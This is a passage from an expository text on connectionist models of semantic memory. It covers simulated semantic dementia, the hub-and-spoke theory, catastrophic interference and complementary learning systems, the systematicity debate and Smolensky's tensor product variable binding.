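With moderate damage, the network does little better than guessing (50% errors) at distinguishing a canary from a robin, but it still nearly always distinguishes a canary from an oak.

Rogers and McClelland simulated damage to the Rumelhart network by adding random noise to the inputs of the Representation units. As the noise grew, the network lost "can sing" for the canary before it lost the bird's more general properties. It also began to attribute leaves to the pine again, an error that training had removed.

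### A network that names, sorts and draws

The Rumelhart network cannot do most of the tests doctors give to patients. *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) described a network that could do versions of them. It had 64 units for visual features such as having limbs, 111 for statements such as "can fly", and 40 for names. A layer of 64 hidden units exchanged activation with all of these and with one another. Visual and verbal units were connected only through this layer.

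To make the training realistic, the researchers analysed the properties people list for 62 objects and the features they include when drawing them. Animals shared many features with one another, while artefacts shared few. Fruits looked more like artefacts than like animals, although people described them differently from both. The researchers then generated 48 artificial objects with similar statistics, eight each of birds, mammals, fruits, vehicles, household objects and tools.

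On each trial, the researchers set the units for an object's name, appearance or description, let activation circulate, and then removed the input. The network had to settle into a stable state in which the object's other properties were active too. Such a state is called an attractor because activity that starts nearby tends to move into it.

The researchers simulated dementia by removing a share of all the connections at random. To test naming, they presented an object's visual features and took the most active name unit as the network's answer if its activation was above 0.5. They repeated the damage 100 times at each level and compared the results with 57 test sessions from 15 patients.

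As damage increased, both the patients and the network more often failed to give any name. Wrong names from the same domain, such as "horse" for a zebra, became more common at first and then rarer. Names from the wrong domain were rare throughout. In the network, the name "zebra" becomes active only in a small region around the zebra's pattern. Slight damage can push activity out of that region, leaving the network with no name to give, or into the horse's attractor. With heavier damage, the attractors for different animals merge, and the merged state supports only general names such as "animal".

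This explanation also predicts that patients should make different errors with animals and artefacts. The patterns for animals lie close together, so a displaced pattern often lands near another animal's and produces that animal's name. The patterns for artefacts are more spread out, so a displaced pattern more often lands far from any other and produces no name. The patients did give more wrong names for animals and more often gave no name for artefacts.

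The most surprising prediction was that damage would make it hard to classify fruits as living things, because the network's hidden layer places them closer to artefacts than to animals. Rogers and colleagues asked patients to sort pictures into living and man-made things, and then the living things into land animals, air creatures, and fruits and vegetables. The most severely affected patients scored at or below chance with fruit on the general task, but almost perfectly on the specific one. For animals and artefacts, patients did better on the general task, as usual.

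A picked apple is an odd example of a living thing, and the specific question only required patients to tell fruit from animals. The results for words were also less clear. Still, a rule that general knowledge always outlasts specific knowledge fails to predict the results for fruit. The network reproduced the pattern, though its effect was weaker than the patients'. Which knowledge survives seems to depend on how similar things are, and similarity usually, but not always, follows the levels of a taxonomy.

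In another test, two patients heard a word such as "duck" and chose between two pictures. They did worst when the other picture was a penguin, better when it was a goat, and best when it was a trumpet. A patient can therefore lose part of a word's meaning and keep the rest.

Three patients also drew objects from their names or after a delay. They almost never left out features common to a whole domain, such as an animal's eyes, but often left out distinctive ones, and the network did the same. Unlike the patients, however, the network omitted more features from artefacts than from animals. The researchers also didn't vary how familiar the objects were, although familiarity strongly affects which names patients can produce.

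### An attempt to repeat the simulation

Guest and Cooper (2012), in *Semantic cognition*, rebuilt this network and trained it on a new set of objects with the same statistics. It performed as well as the original before damage. After damage, it matched the patients' total number of drawing errors but lacked much of the rest of the pattern.

With between 10% and 70% of its connections removed, the network's most common naming error was to give a name from the wrong domain, such as calling an animal by the name of an artefact. Patients hardly ever do this. The network's ability to sort pictures into living and man-made things also fell to chance, whereas patients keep this ability until late in the disease. At most levels of damage, the network wrongly added more features to drawings of artefacts than to drawings of animals, while patients do the reverse.

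The original paper did not fully describe its learning algorithm, and the two networks differed in learning rate and length of training. Guest and Cooper also suspect that the random starting weights may matter, and they recommend reporting results from several separately trained networks. Damaging one network 100 times can't show whether the starting weights matter, because all 100 damaged versions come from the same training run.

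The argument from distances seems right, but it leaves out how activity moves after damage. Removing connections can change the attractors, and the network may then settle far from where it started. The original simulation shows that a network can break down as patients do, though the rebuilt one shows that the training data alone don't guarantee it.

### The hub and its spokes

In the late nineteenth century, Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert proposed that a concept is a set of linked memories in different parts of the brain. The taste of an apple would activate memories of its appearance, its name and how to peel it, each stored in its own sensory, motor or language area. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (Lambon Ralph, 2014) calls modern versions of this idea "distributed-only" accounts. Wernicke and Meynert thought only damage throughout the brain could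 destroy concepts. But semantic dementia begins with damage to a fairly limited region, and patients have trouble with words, pictures, tastes and smells alike.

The hub-and-spoke theory keeps the separate areas as "spokes" and adds a "hub" in the anterior temporal lobes that connects them. This applies the convergence principle to the brain and lets the hub learn similarities that no single sense reveals. The hidden layer in Rogers and colleagues' network is a simple version of such a hub.

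Researchers had overlooked this region partly because of their methods. Many classic theories of language came from studying stroke patients, but strokes rarely damage both anterior temporal lobes. Functional brain scans often failed to cover the area or picked up a poor signal from it.

Later work did not depend on patients with dementia. Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2007), in *Anterior temporal lobes mediate semantic representation*, applied magnetic pulses over the left anterior temporal lobe of healthy volunteers, who became slower at naming pictures and judging synonyms but not at number tasks of similar difficulty. In *Immediate neural impact and incomplete compensation after semantic hub disconnection* (2023), Kocsis and colleagues recorded from the brains of two patients minutes before and after surgeons disconnected the left anterior temporal lobe. Responses to speech changed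 immediately in auditory and frontal areas that the surgeons had not touched. The study had only two patients, but the changes happened too quickly to be explained by the slow spread of disease.

### Having knowledge and using it

Stroke patients with semantic aphasia also fail tests of meaning, but they seem to retain their knowledge and have trouble selecting the parts a task requires. Someone making a sandwich, for example, has to ignore what they know about knives and cutting when using a knife to spread butter or scoop chutney. Lambon Ralph calls the ability to select relevant knowledge semantic control and links it to a network that includes the prefrontal cortex and the back of the temporal lobe.

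Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph (2018), in *Concepts, Control, and Context*, added control and a buffer to a hub-and-spoke network. The network receives words in sequence, and the buffer feeds its previous state back to it as an extra input, so the same word, such as "bark", can produce different patterns in different contexts. The network learns to predict the words that follow, as well as the sensory and motor properties of the things that the words name. It learns abstract words from the words they occur with, and links them indirectly to the sensory properties of the concrete words among these.

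The control mechanism sends extra input to the network to strengthen a weak association when a task requires it. Hoffman and colleagues damaged this mechanism and the stored knowledge separately, and closely reproduced the difference between semantic aphasia and semantic dementia. This is a useful demonstration, but they gave the network two separate parts because evidence from patients had already suggested that division.

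*Reverse-engineering the cortical architecture for controlled semantic cognition* (Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph, 2021) compared how well networks with different arrangements of layers learned similarities across the senses and produced only the properties that a context calls for. The best design had a single hub several layers away from the senses, with a few direct connections that bypassed the layers in between. It worked best when control acted on the layers nearer the senses rather than on the hub. This gives a reason why a brain might have a hub, though evolution does not necessarily find the best design.

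### Living things and tools

Semantic dementia usually affects knowledge of all kinds of things, but some other patients lose knowledge of one category much more than another. In 1984 Warrington and Tim Shallice described patients recovering from herpes encephalitis, a viral infection that often damages the temporal lobes. The patients knew much less about living things than about man-made objects. A few patients with other injuries show the reverse. These category-specific deficits seem to suggest that the brain stores different categories in different places.

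Warrington and Shallice proposed instead that the brain separates kinds of information. People tell animals apart mostly by how they look, and tools more by what they do. Farah and McClelland tested this proposal in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (1991). They first asked people to mark the visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things, but by only 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things.

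They then built a network with visual and functional semantic units, in those proportions for each kind of thing. It had no separate store for living things. Damaging the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, while damaging the functional units mainly impaired knowledge of nonliving things.

Patients who had trouble with living things often did badly on functional questions about them too, which seemed to contradict the proposal. Farah and McClelland found the same pattern in the damaged network. The semantic units helped activate one another, and a living thing had so few functional units that they could not become fully active without input from the visual ones.

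Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen (1998) showed how widespread damage, as in Alzheimer's disease, could also cause category-specific deficits. In their explanation, animals have many shared features that are correlated, so these can compensate for one another after mild damage, but when enough of them fail, the rest tend to fail too. An artefact's features have less of this support, so the network loses them more gradually. The more impaired category can therefore change as the disease progresses.

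In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain* (1998), Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton rejected explanations of this type and argued that evolution has given people separate neural systems for a few domains that mattered for survival, such as animals and edible plants. Their patient EW had lost knowledge of animals but not of fruit and vegetables, although people identify both largely by sight. EW also did equally badly on visual and non-visual questions about animals. Farah and McClelland's network can explain some loss of functional knowledge, but it is hard to see how it would lose visual and functional knowledge equally, or keep knowledge of fruit and vegetables intact.

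A case that Farah and Rabinowitz published in 2003 is even harder to explain through learning. A boy they called Adam had meningitis when he was one day old. At 16 he knew far less about living things than about nonliving ones, even though he had had his whole childhood to learn about animals with the undamaged parts of his brain.

Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017), in *A unified theory of semantic representation and its disorders*, take a position between the two. Their network learned all its concepts by one general rule, but its connections followed the main pathways found in human brains. Some regions came to respond more to animals and others more to tools because of the areas they connected to, and damage in different places produced different category-specific deficits. Adam's infection could have destroyed a region whose connections no other region could replace. Caramazza and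 Bradford Mahon have also come to emphasise connections, so the disagreement is now largely about whether evolution shaped those connections for particular domains. Researchers cannot settle that by damaging an adult network.

### The case against an anterior hub

The location of the damage in semantic dementia is the main evidence for the hub, but some specialists in the disease interpret it differently. In *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019) compared test scores with brain scans in 32 patients with semantic dementia and 71 with a related disease that mainly affects behaviour. Patients with more damage at the tip of the temporal lobe were worse at naming, but in semantic dementia, understanding of words was more closely linked to damage further back.

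The patients' errors supported the same conclusion. A patient who says "when it rains" for an umbrella probably knows what an umbrella is but cannot find the word, and such answers were associated with damage at the tip of the temporal lobe. The answer "don't know", which suggests a loss of the concept itself, was associated with damage further back. Snowden and colleagues conclude that the anterior temporal lobe is not a semantic hub.

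These correlations have weaknesses, however. Nearly everyone with semantic dementia already has severe damage at the front of the temporal lobe, so differences between patients there may be too small to predict much. The damage spreads backwards as the disease advances, so damage further back may partly indicate how advanced the disease is. Hub theorists also place the centre of the hub on the underside of the anterior temporal lobe, not at its tip.

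Differences between the left and right temporal lobes are a more serious problem for the original theory. Patients with mostly left-sided damage have more trouble with words, while those with mostly right-sided damage often fail to recognise faces. Hub theorists now describe a single hub that spans both lobes, with each part influenced by the areas it connects to most strongly. This fits the patient data better, but makes the hub harder to distinguish from a distributed system whose connections are densest in the temporal lobes.

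Others place the hub elsewhere. The neurologist Norman Geschwind thought that the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, was well placed to combine the information that makes up a word's meaning. Scans show that activity there differs between real and invented words. But this activity often drops below its resting level during such tasks, and many tasks unrelated to meaning also engage the region, so its role is hard to interpret. Silveri considers the hub-and-spoke theory the strongest of those that propose a region where information converges, because evidence from patients and scans supports it. Anand and colleagues also argue that damage to one region could not affect every category and every sense if knowledge had no hub.

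In *Breakdown of category-specific word representations*, Shtyrov, Efremov and colleagues (2023) argue that the simulations are circular, because modellers assign meaning to a hub, damage the hub, and then conclude that meaning has suffered. This is a fair criticism of models in which the researcher supplies the hub's patterns. It is less so of the model by Rogers and colleagues, which learned its own patterns and was tested on names and drawings. But the hub in that network was also the only route between vision and language, so damaging it was bound to disrupt naming. The simulation explains how knowledge breaks down if there is a hub, but it is much weaker evidence that there is one.

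Shtyrov and colleagues built a network of twelve areas with connections modelled on those of the human brain. It learns by strengthening connections between cells that are active together, without backpropagation. Each word comes to activate a group of cells spread over several areas, so no single area holds its meaning. When the researchers damaged the anterior temporal area, the network's ability to recognise words declined more than its ability to repeat them, as in patients. So a network can reproduce this feature of the disease even if the damaged area is only one part of a distributed system.

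The network also predicts that patients should lose words for objects faster than words for actions, because object words depend more on the visual areas next to the damage. It predicts that losing connecting fibres should do more harm than losing the same proportion of cells. Researchers could test both predictions by scanning patients repeatedly and testing them on matched sets of words over time.

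## How can slowly changing weights take in a new fact?

The Rumelhart network can find a suitable pattern for a sparrow without changing any weights, but it doesn't store that pattern. A child who hears once that penguins can't fly, however, may still know it a week later. In a network that learns in small steps, a single example changes the weights too little to store such a fact. Around 1990, psychologists showed that training a network on a new fact alone until it gives the right answer can erase what it learned before.

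### Learning the twos and losing the ones

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with simple addition, as French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). They used backpropagation to train a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1. Once it had mastered these, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. Within five trials of this new training, its accuracy on the ones sums had fallen from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero.

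McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had asked people to learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", and then new partners for the same nonsense syllables. People forgot the first partners gradually, and could still recall more than half of them after learning the second list. McCloskey and Cohen gave their network a similar task, with extra input units to indicate which list it should answer from. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second list right, according to *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995).

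McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. Roger Ratcliff independently reported it in 1990 in networks of several types and sizes. Ratcliff's networks also became worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, whereas people get better at this.

Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that failed such a test could often relearn the old answers very quickly, which suggests that traces of them remained in the weights. Later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

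Animals sometimes forget this way too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8. When the interval went back to 40 seconds, they showed no sign of benefiting from their earlier learning. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. French notes that a simple backpropagation network would behave almost exactly like this.

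### Why overlap both helps and harms

Catastrophic interference comes from the same overlap between patterns that lets a network generalise. In the four-item example from the linear theory, a fully trained network that learned a new fact about the canary extended it to the salmon at a strength of 0.37, because their hidden patterns overlap. The same happens when training changes an old answer. Suppose we train that network on the canary alone to answer that canaries can't move, and change only the weights leading to the output. As the canary's output for moving falls from 1 to 0, the salmon's falls by 0.37, to 0.63. The same weight change would produce a sensible inference if salmon couldn't move either, but they can, so it damages a correct answer.

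When training covers all the items, the next salmon example pushes the salmon's output back up, which doesn't happen when the network trains on the canary alone.

One remedy is to make the patterns overlap less. French did this by slightly raising the activation of the most active hidden units for each item and lowering the rest, so that only a few units represented each item. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as the network did not have too many patterns to learn. But such sparse patterns also made networks worse at generalising to new items. At the extreme, giving each item its own hidden unit would prevent both interference and generalisation.

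### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain avoids this trade-off with two complementary learning systems. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, as the Rumelhart network does. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, learns quickly and uses sparse patterns, in which few neurons are active at once.

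Much of the evidence for a separate fast system came from people with amnesia. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient whose surgery had removed large parts of both hippocampi and some surrounding tissue. HM had great difficulty remembering anything from after the operation or from the weeks and months before it, but kept older memories and normal intelligence. In some severe cases of amnesia, the lost period goes back 15 years or more. Patients with semantic dementia show roughly the opposite pattern. In two experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats that lost it later did much better. Memories seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become independent of it.

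According to the theory, hearing about penguins produces a pattern of activity across the cortex. The hippocampus stores a compressed version of this pattern by making large changes to its own connections. Later, a fragment of the pattern is enough for the hippocampus to retrieve the rest, and its connections back to the cortex restore the original activity there. This replay can also happen during rest and sleep. Each replay gives the cortex another training example, and the small weight changes add up until the cortex can recall the fact without the hippocampus.

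The hippocampus can make large weight changes safely because its sparse patterns share few neurons. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, call this pattern separation. In a bank of 1,000 units, two random patterns would share about 250 active units if each had 500, but usually none if each had 20.

McClelland and colleagues argue that the cortex should learn slowly because its weights need to reflect many experiences, not just the latest. Suppose a weight tracks how often birds fly and stands at 0.95. Each new bird moves it a fraction of the way towards 1 if the bird flies, or towards 0 if it doesn't. If that fraction, the learning rate, is 0.5, a single penguin lowers the weight to 0.475. If it is 0.01, the weight falls only to about 0.94. Large steps cause a further problem in networks with hidden layers, where the best change to one weight depends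 on other weights that are changing at the same time.

The theory also suggests why, as Tulving had observed, semantic memory keeps no record of how people acquired it. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on television during a family reunion. If the person later recalls the landing in many different settings, these occasions have only the landing and Armstrong's words in common. The cortex therefore gradually learns what Armstrong said, but not where the person heard it.

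There was already some evidence of replay. In 1994, Wilson and McNaughton reported recording 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the rat hippocampus. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it later rested or slept, but they had not done so when it slept before exploring. But McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of the hippocampus reviving patterns in the cortex.

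### Teaching the network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues tested the value of interleaved learning, which mixes old and new examples. They took a Rumelhart network that had learned about eight plants and animals over 500 epochs and taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. The penguin therefore had the category of the robin and the abilities of the salmon. They compared focused training, which used only examples about the penguin, with interleaved training, which also included all the old examples. The learning rate was the same in both.

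The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused training. But it also began to answer that all the other animals, and to a lesser extent the plants, could swim and couldn't fly. This is true of fish, so its answers about the fish improved slightly, but its answers about the robin and the canary became much worse.

With interleaved training, the network needed many more examples of the penguin, because examples of other birds kept pulling the shared weights back. It eventually learned what penguins can do with barely any interference. On this theory, the hippocampus stores the new facts about penguins while the cortex learns them more slowly.

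### When the cortex learns quickly

The 1995 theory described cortical learning as slow. In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues published an experiment on rats that challenged this. McClelland (2013) describes it in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems Theory*. Over several weeks, the rats learned that each of six flavours of food signalled a different place in an arena where they could dig up more. Then, in a single session, the researchers replaced two of these pairs with new flavours and new places close to the old ones.

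The next day, the rats searched in the right new places. Two days after the session, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of them. These rats still remembered both the old and the new pairs, so some other part of the brain must have taken in the new pairs within 48 hours. In an unfamiliar arena, even intact rats learned new pairs as slowly as they had learned the first six. In a second study, in 2011, Tse and colleagues found that genes linked to changes in connections were more active in several parts of the cortex after rats learned two new pairs in a familiar arena than after they encountered six in an unfamiliar one.

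McClelland pointed out that the penguin had contradicted part of what the network had learned about birds. He then tried animals more consistent with that knowledge, including a trout with the same properties as the familiar fish and a cardinal that flew like the familiar birds. Even with focused training, the network learned each much faster than the penguin and with little interference.

The difference comes from the errors that travel back through the network. For the trout, the errors on "fish" and "swim" both push its input weights towards the pattern for a fish. The network soon answers correctly, before the weights shared with other animals have changed much. For the penguin, the errors on "bird" and "swim" push its input weights in conflicting directions, and the network can remove the remaining error only by changing the shared weights.

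McClelland therefore proposed describing cortical learning as "prior-knowledge dependent" instead of slow. French reports an earlier sign of this: when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference.

But learning about the trout hardly counts as learning a new fact, because the network only had to link a new input to properties that already went together. McClelland concedes that this may be one of the easiest things to learn. The rats' task may have been almost as easy, since each new place was next to one they already knew.

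In *Integration of new information in memory*, McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) used a more realistic case. They trained a linear network on eight plants and animals, including a small, meek sparrow and a large, fierce hawk. They then added a sparrowhawk, which was small and fierce and had one property that none of the others had.

The squared error on the sparrowhawk fell from 9 to 2.5 after a handful of examples, by which point the network treated it as an average bird. This required changes only to the sparrowhawk's own input weights, so it did not harm the network's knowledge of the other items. To remove the remaining error, the network had to learn a new mode that distinguished the sparrowhawk from the other two birds. With interleaved training, this took as long as learning all nine items from scratch. Focused training badly damaged the network's knowledge of the other birds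 and slightly damaged its knowledge of the fish, but did not affect its knowledge of the plants.

This suggested how interleaving could work even though nobody can go over everything they know each time they learn something. In another simulation, each epoch included all three birds once, each fish only a fifth as often, and no plants. The network learned as much per epoch as before, from the equivalent of 3.4 examples instead of 9. Similarly, a person with a new pet might need to be reminded only of other pets, which the new one may bring to mind anyway. However, McClelland and colleagues did not find a similar advantage with some other training sets and networks.

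### Does a second system answer the objection?

Proponents of the theory accept the critics' central point, that slowly changing weights with overlapping patterns can't do everything human memory does. In *Semantic Cognition: Its Nature, Its Development, and Its Neural Basis*, McClelland, Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2009) say that their theory has two learning systems and their account of semantic memory focuses on the slow one. In 2016, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland wrote that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems", in an abstract included in Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*.

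Larger networks still had this problem in 2024, when the survey *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* reported that deep networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to keep learning without forgetting. McClelland and colleagues noted in 2020 that such networks succeed because of interleaving on a massive scale.

The hippocampus in this theory still stores knowledge in the strengths of connections, as the cortex does, so the theory does not return to Quillian's filing system. The two differ in how fast they learn and how much their patterns overlap. Scoville and Milner had described HM more than thirty years before McCloskey and Cohen published their results, so the hippocampus's role in memory was not invented to rescue the networks.

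The theory weakens the claim that general knowledge lies in slowly learned weights, because a fact may depend on the hippocampus for a long time after someone learns it. The later revisions don't change this much. The cortex quickly learns the parts of a fact that a person could almost have guessed, but it still takes time to learn the most informative parts, such as the new pet's name. Even for facts that fit, the hippocampus seems to be necessary at first. Tse's rats could not learn new pairs after losing the hippocampus, even in the familiar arena. A model of the cortex alone therefore doesn't explain how people learn a fact after being told it once.

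The theory also predicts that people without a working hippocampus need a lot of repetition to learn new facts. Many amnesic patients do learn this way, but some reportedly pick up new general knowledge normally, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

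## Can a network without symbols represent structured facts and rules?

Every fact that the Rumelhart network learns consists of an item, a relation and a property, as in "canary, can, sing". But people also know that cats eat canaries and that canaries don't eat cats. Both facts involve the same two animals and the same verb, so to tell them apart, a memory has to record which animal does the eating as well as which things go together.

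In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionist networks cannot represent structured facts and rules the way minds do. They defended the classical theory that we think by manipulating symbols with a sentence-like structure. They accepted that networks contain representations, but objected that these representations have no parts for mental processes to work on.

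### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn began with productivity, the ability to understand indefinitely many sentences. They argued that a finite brain can do this only by building sentences out of reusable parts. Rumelhart and McClelland had already denied that this ability is essential to human thought, pointing out how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which can be extended just as far. They thought the harder sentence overloads people's memory but doesn't reveal a gap in their knowledge. But treating people's ability as unlimited is partly a choice about how to idealise it, so Fodor and Pylyshyn moved on to an argument that doesn't need that assumption.

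That argument starts from systematicity, the fact that whoever can think one thought can think others built from the same parts. In outline:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means the same in both.
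4. The representations in a connectionist network have no such parts. A network could have a unit for one thought and none for the other.
5. So the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level of thoughts.

Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows a native language like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the point applied beyond language. It would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

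The third step depends on compositionality, the principle that a part makes about the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, had suggested that a network's pattern for a word changes with context, and that the different versions share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that resemblance is not enough. "Furrier than" resembles "slower than" in some ways, but if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris.

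For the fourth step, they considered a network that codes "John loves the girl" with one unit for John-as-lover and another for the-girl-as-loved. This code records who loves whom, but it relates John-as-lover to John-as-loved no more closely than to an unrelated feature, such as having a handle. It therefore doesn't explain why a mind with a unit for John-as-lover should also have one for John-as-loved.

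### Explain it or implement it

A modeller could decide to build only networks that can represent both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a theory must also explain why all minds can represent both, and that a symbol system was the only known mechanism. Modellers can build a symbol system from connectionist units, as engineers build one from transistors, but then the symbol system is the theory of thinking, and the network only describes the machinery that runs it. If this argument is right, connectionist networks either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement a classical system.

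Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that much of the evidence for connectionism concerns only how the brain implements cognition. For example, they held that we can't infer whether brains process symbols from the fact that they tolerate moderate damage. This seems right about damage in general, but it is less convincing about semantic dementia. The order in which patients lose knowledge depends on how similar the concepts are, and similarity between concepts is part of psychology, not implementation.

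They also allowed that networks might handle the part of thinking that consists of statistical inference, but doubted that this part was large. A connectionist who studies semantic memory could almost accept that role for networks, because much of what people do with general knowledge is statistical inference, such as expecting an unfamiliar bird to have feathers.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a logical fault in the argument. It is meant to apply to all networks, whether they represent a concept with one unit or many, and no step in it exempts networks built to run symbol systems. If it were sound, it would prove that those networks can't represent structured thoughts either, but everyone agrees that they can. Chalmers compares this to a proof that life could not arise on any planet, whose author responds to the example of Earth by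 saying that the proof applies only to other planets.

Chalmers traced the mistake to the claim that spreading a representation over many units makes no difference. If one fixed unit stands for John, the network can only switch it on or off. But a pattern over many units can change with John's role in the thought, and later layers can respond to the change. Such patterns could therefore represent structure, although most networks of the 1980s, including Rumelhart's, made little use of this. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out that many connectionists had tried to build structured representations, which makes it hard to say that connectionism rejects them.

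Eric Lormand insisted in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* that a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum, who build models with explicit structures, suggested in *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008) that their approach and connectionism work at different levels and may be compatible.

### What the Rumelhart network leaves out

The fact CAN(cat, eat, canary) relates three things. The Rumelhart network has places for "cat", "can" and "eat" but none for the canary. A modeller could add an Attribute unit for "eat canaries" and another for "be eaten by cats", but these would be separate units, like John-as-lover and John-as-loved. Teaching the network that cats eat canaries would therefore do almost nothing to teach it what happens to canaries.

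Causal facts are even harder to represent. "The canary flew off because the cat came near" and "the child cried because the canary flew off" each relate whole events, but the Item layer can represent only single items.

Some rules hold regardless of their subject matter. Someone who hears that a dax is a wug, and that a wug is a zav, can infer that a dax is a zav without knowing what any of them are. In the Rumelhart network, "wug" would be an output, and the "ISA" relation can only be paired with an input item, so the network can't be queried about what a wug is. The psychologist James Hampton (2008), in *Context, categories and modality*, wondered how one could query the network about whether trees have roots, since it has no input for trees in general. Backpropagation to representation partly solves this problem. One can find a pattern of activation that turns on "tree", hold it in place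 and pair it with "has". The network should then produce "roots", because oaks and pines have them. But the network has had no training on wugs, so this method gives it no basis for the dax inference.

Hampton also pointed out that the network learns that a robin is a robin, that a robin is a bird and that a robin is red, and produces all three answers in the same way. The first is true by definition. The second is necessarily true, or close to it. The third is true of most adult robins and, according to Hampton, only of males in Europe. One could perhaps measure how far the robin's pattern has to move before "bird" switches off, and compare that with "red". That would show which property is more central to the network's representation of a robin, but not whether either property is necessary.

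Hampton proposed a test that uses backpropagation to representation to search for a pattern for something large and yellow with petals, and then for something with roots, gills and feathers. If the network soon finds a pattern for the first but never finds a good one for the second, it has learned something about which combinations of features are possible. The test would be worth running because the network could pass it without anyone adding a rule.

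Gary Marcus made the point about rules more generally in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In his example, a network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a binary number, and it is trained to copy its input using only even numbers. When tested on 1111, people who have seen the same examples answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. The last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights from the last input unit never changed, like the weight from "gills" in the robin example, and the last output unit learned only to stay off. People seem to learn that "the output is whatever the input is", where "whatever" acts as a variable, a placeholder for any input.

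Marcus also thought that such networks confuse individuals with kinds. Suppose two canaries, Pip and Dot, look and behave alike. A network that represents them by their properties gives them nearly the same pattern. If it then learns that Pip has broken a wing, it applies that fact to Dot almost as strongly, by the same rule that spread facts from the canary to the salmon. The fast-learning system in the hippocampus might keep the two birds apart, and a theory of general knowledge can reasonably leave such facts to that system. But people reason about individuals and kinds together all the time, as when they infer that Pip can't fly for now although canaries can.

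### Binding by multiplication

Variable binding means linking a value to a variable, such as the cat to the role of eater. Many connectionist models used slots for this. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English, had a separate pool of input units for each of seven neighbouring letters, so the pool a letter appeared in indicated its position. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) wanted both the letters and the positions to be distributed patterns over the same units.

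The method multiplies each number in the pattern for a filler (the thing) by each number in the pattern for its role, and then adds up the results for all the pairs. Let the fillers be cat = (1, 2) and canary = (2, 1), and the roles eater = (0.6, 0.8) and eaten = (0.8, −0.6). For "the cat eats the canary":

- cat with eater = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)
- canary with eaten = (1.6, −1.2, 0.8, −0.6)
- sum = (2.2, −0.4, 2.0, 1.0)

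"The canary eats the cat" comes out as (2.0, 1.0, 2.2, −0.4). If we had just added the two fillers, both sentences would have come out as (3, 3).

To find out who did the eating, multiply each half of the sum by the pattern for eater:

- (2.2 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × 0.8) = 1
- (2.0 × 0.6) + (1.0 × 0.8) = 2

This gives (1, 2), which is the cat. The pattern for eaten gives (2, 1), which is the canary. The answers are exact because the two role patterns are at right angles. If eaten were (1, 0) instead, the two roles would overlap by 0.6, and the first query would give the cat plus 0.6 of the canary, or (2.2, 2.6). Even then, querying with (0, 1.25) instead of the eater pattern would recover the cat exactly. Exact recovery becomes impossible only when there are more roles than the units can keep apart.

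A whole sentence can fill a role, such as the cause of the child's crying, so the method can represent nested facts. But the number of units needed grows quickly with nesting. With 100 numbers for each filler and 10 for each role, a simple fact needs 1,000 units, and a fact nested three deep needs 100,000. Smolensky noted that a network can also store larger structures in a fixed number of units, but its answers get gradually worse, which at least resembles people's trouble with sentences inside sentences.

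In Smolensky's proposal, the network's patterns of activity can often be usefully described in symbols, but the network processes them in the usual connectionist way, through many weak influences acting at once. He did not want the network to implement a symbol system, because the implementation would be "just as brittle" as the original.

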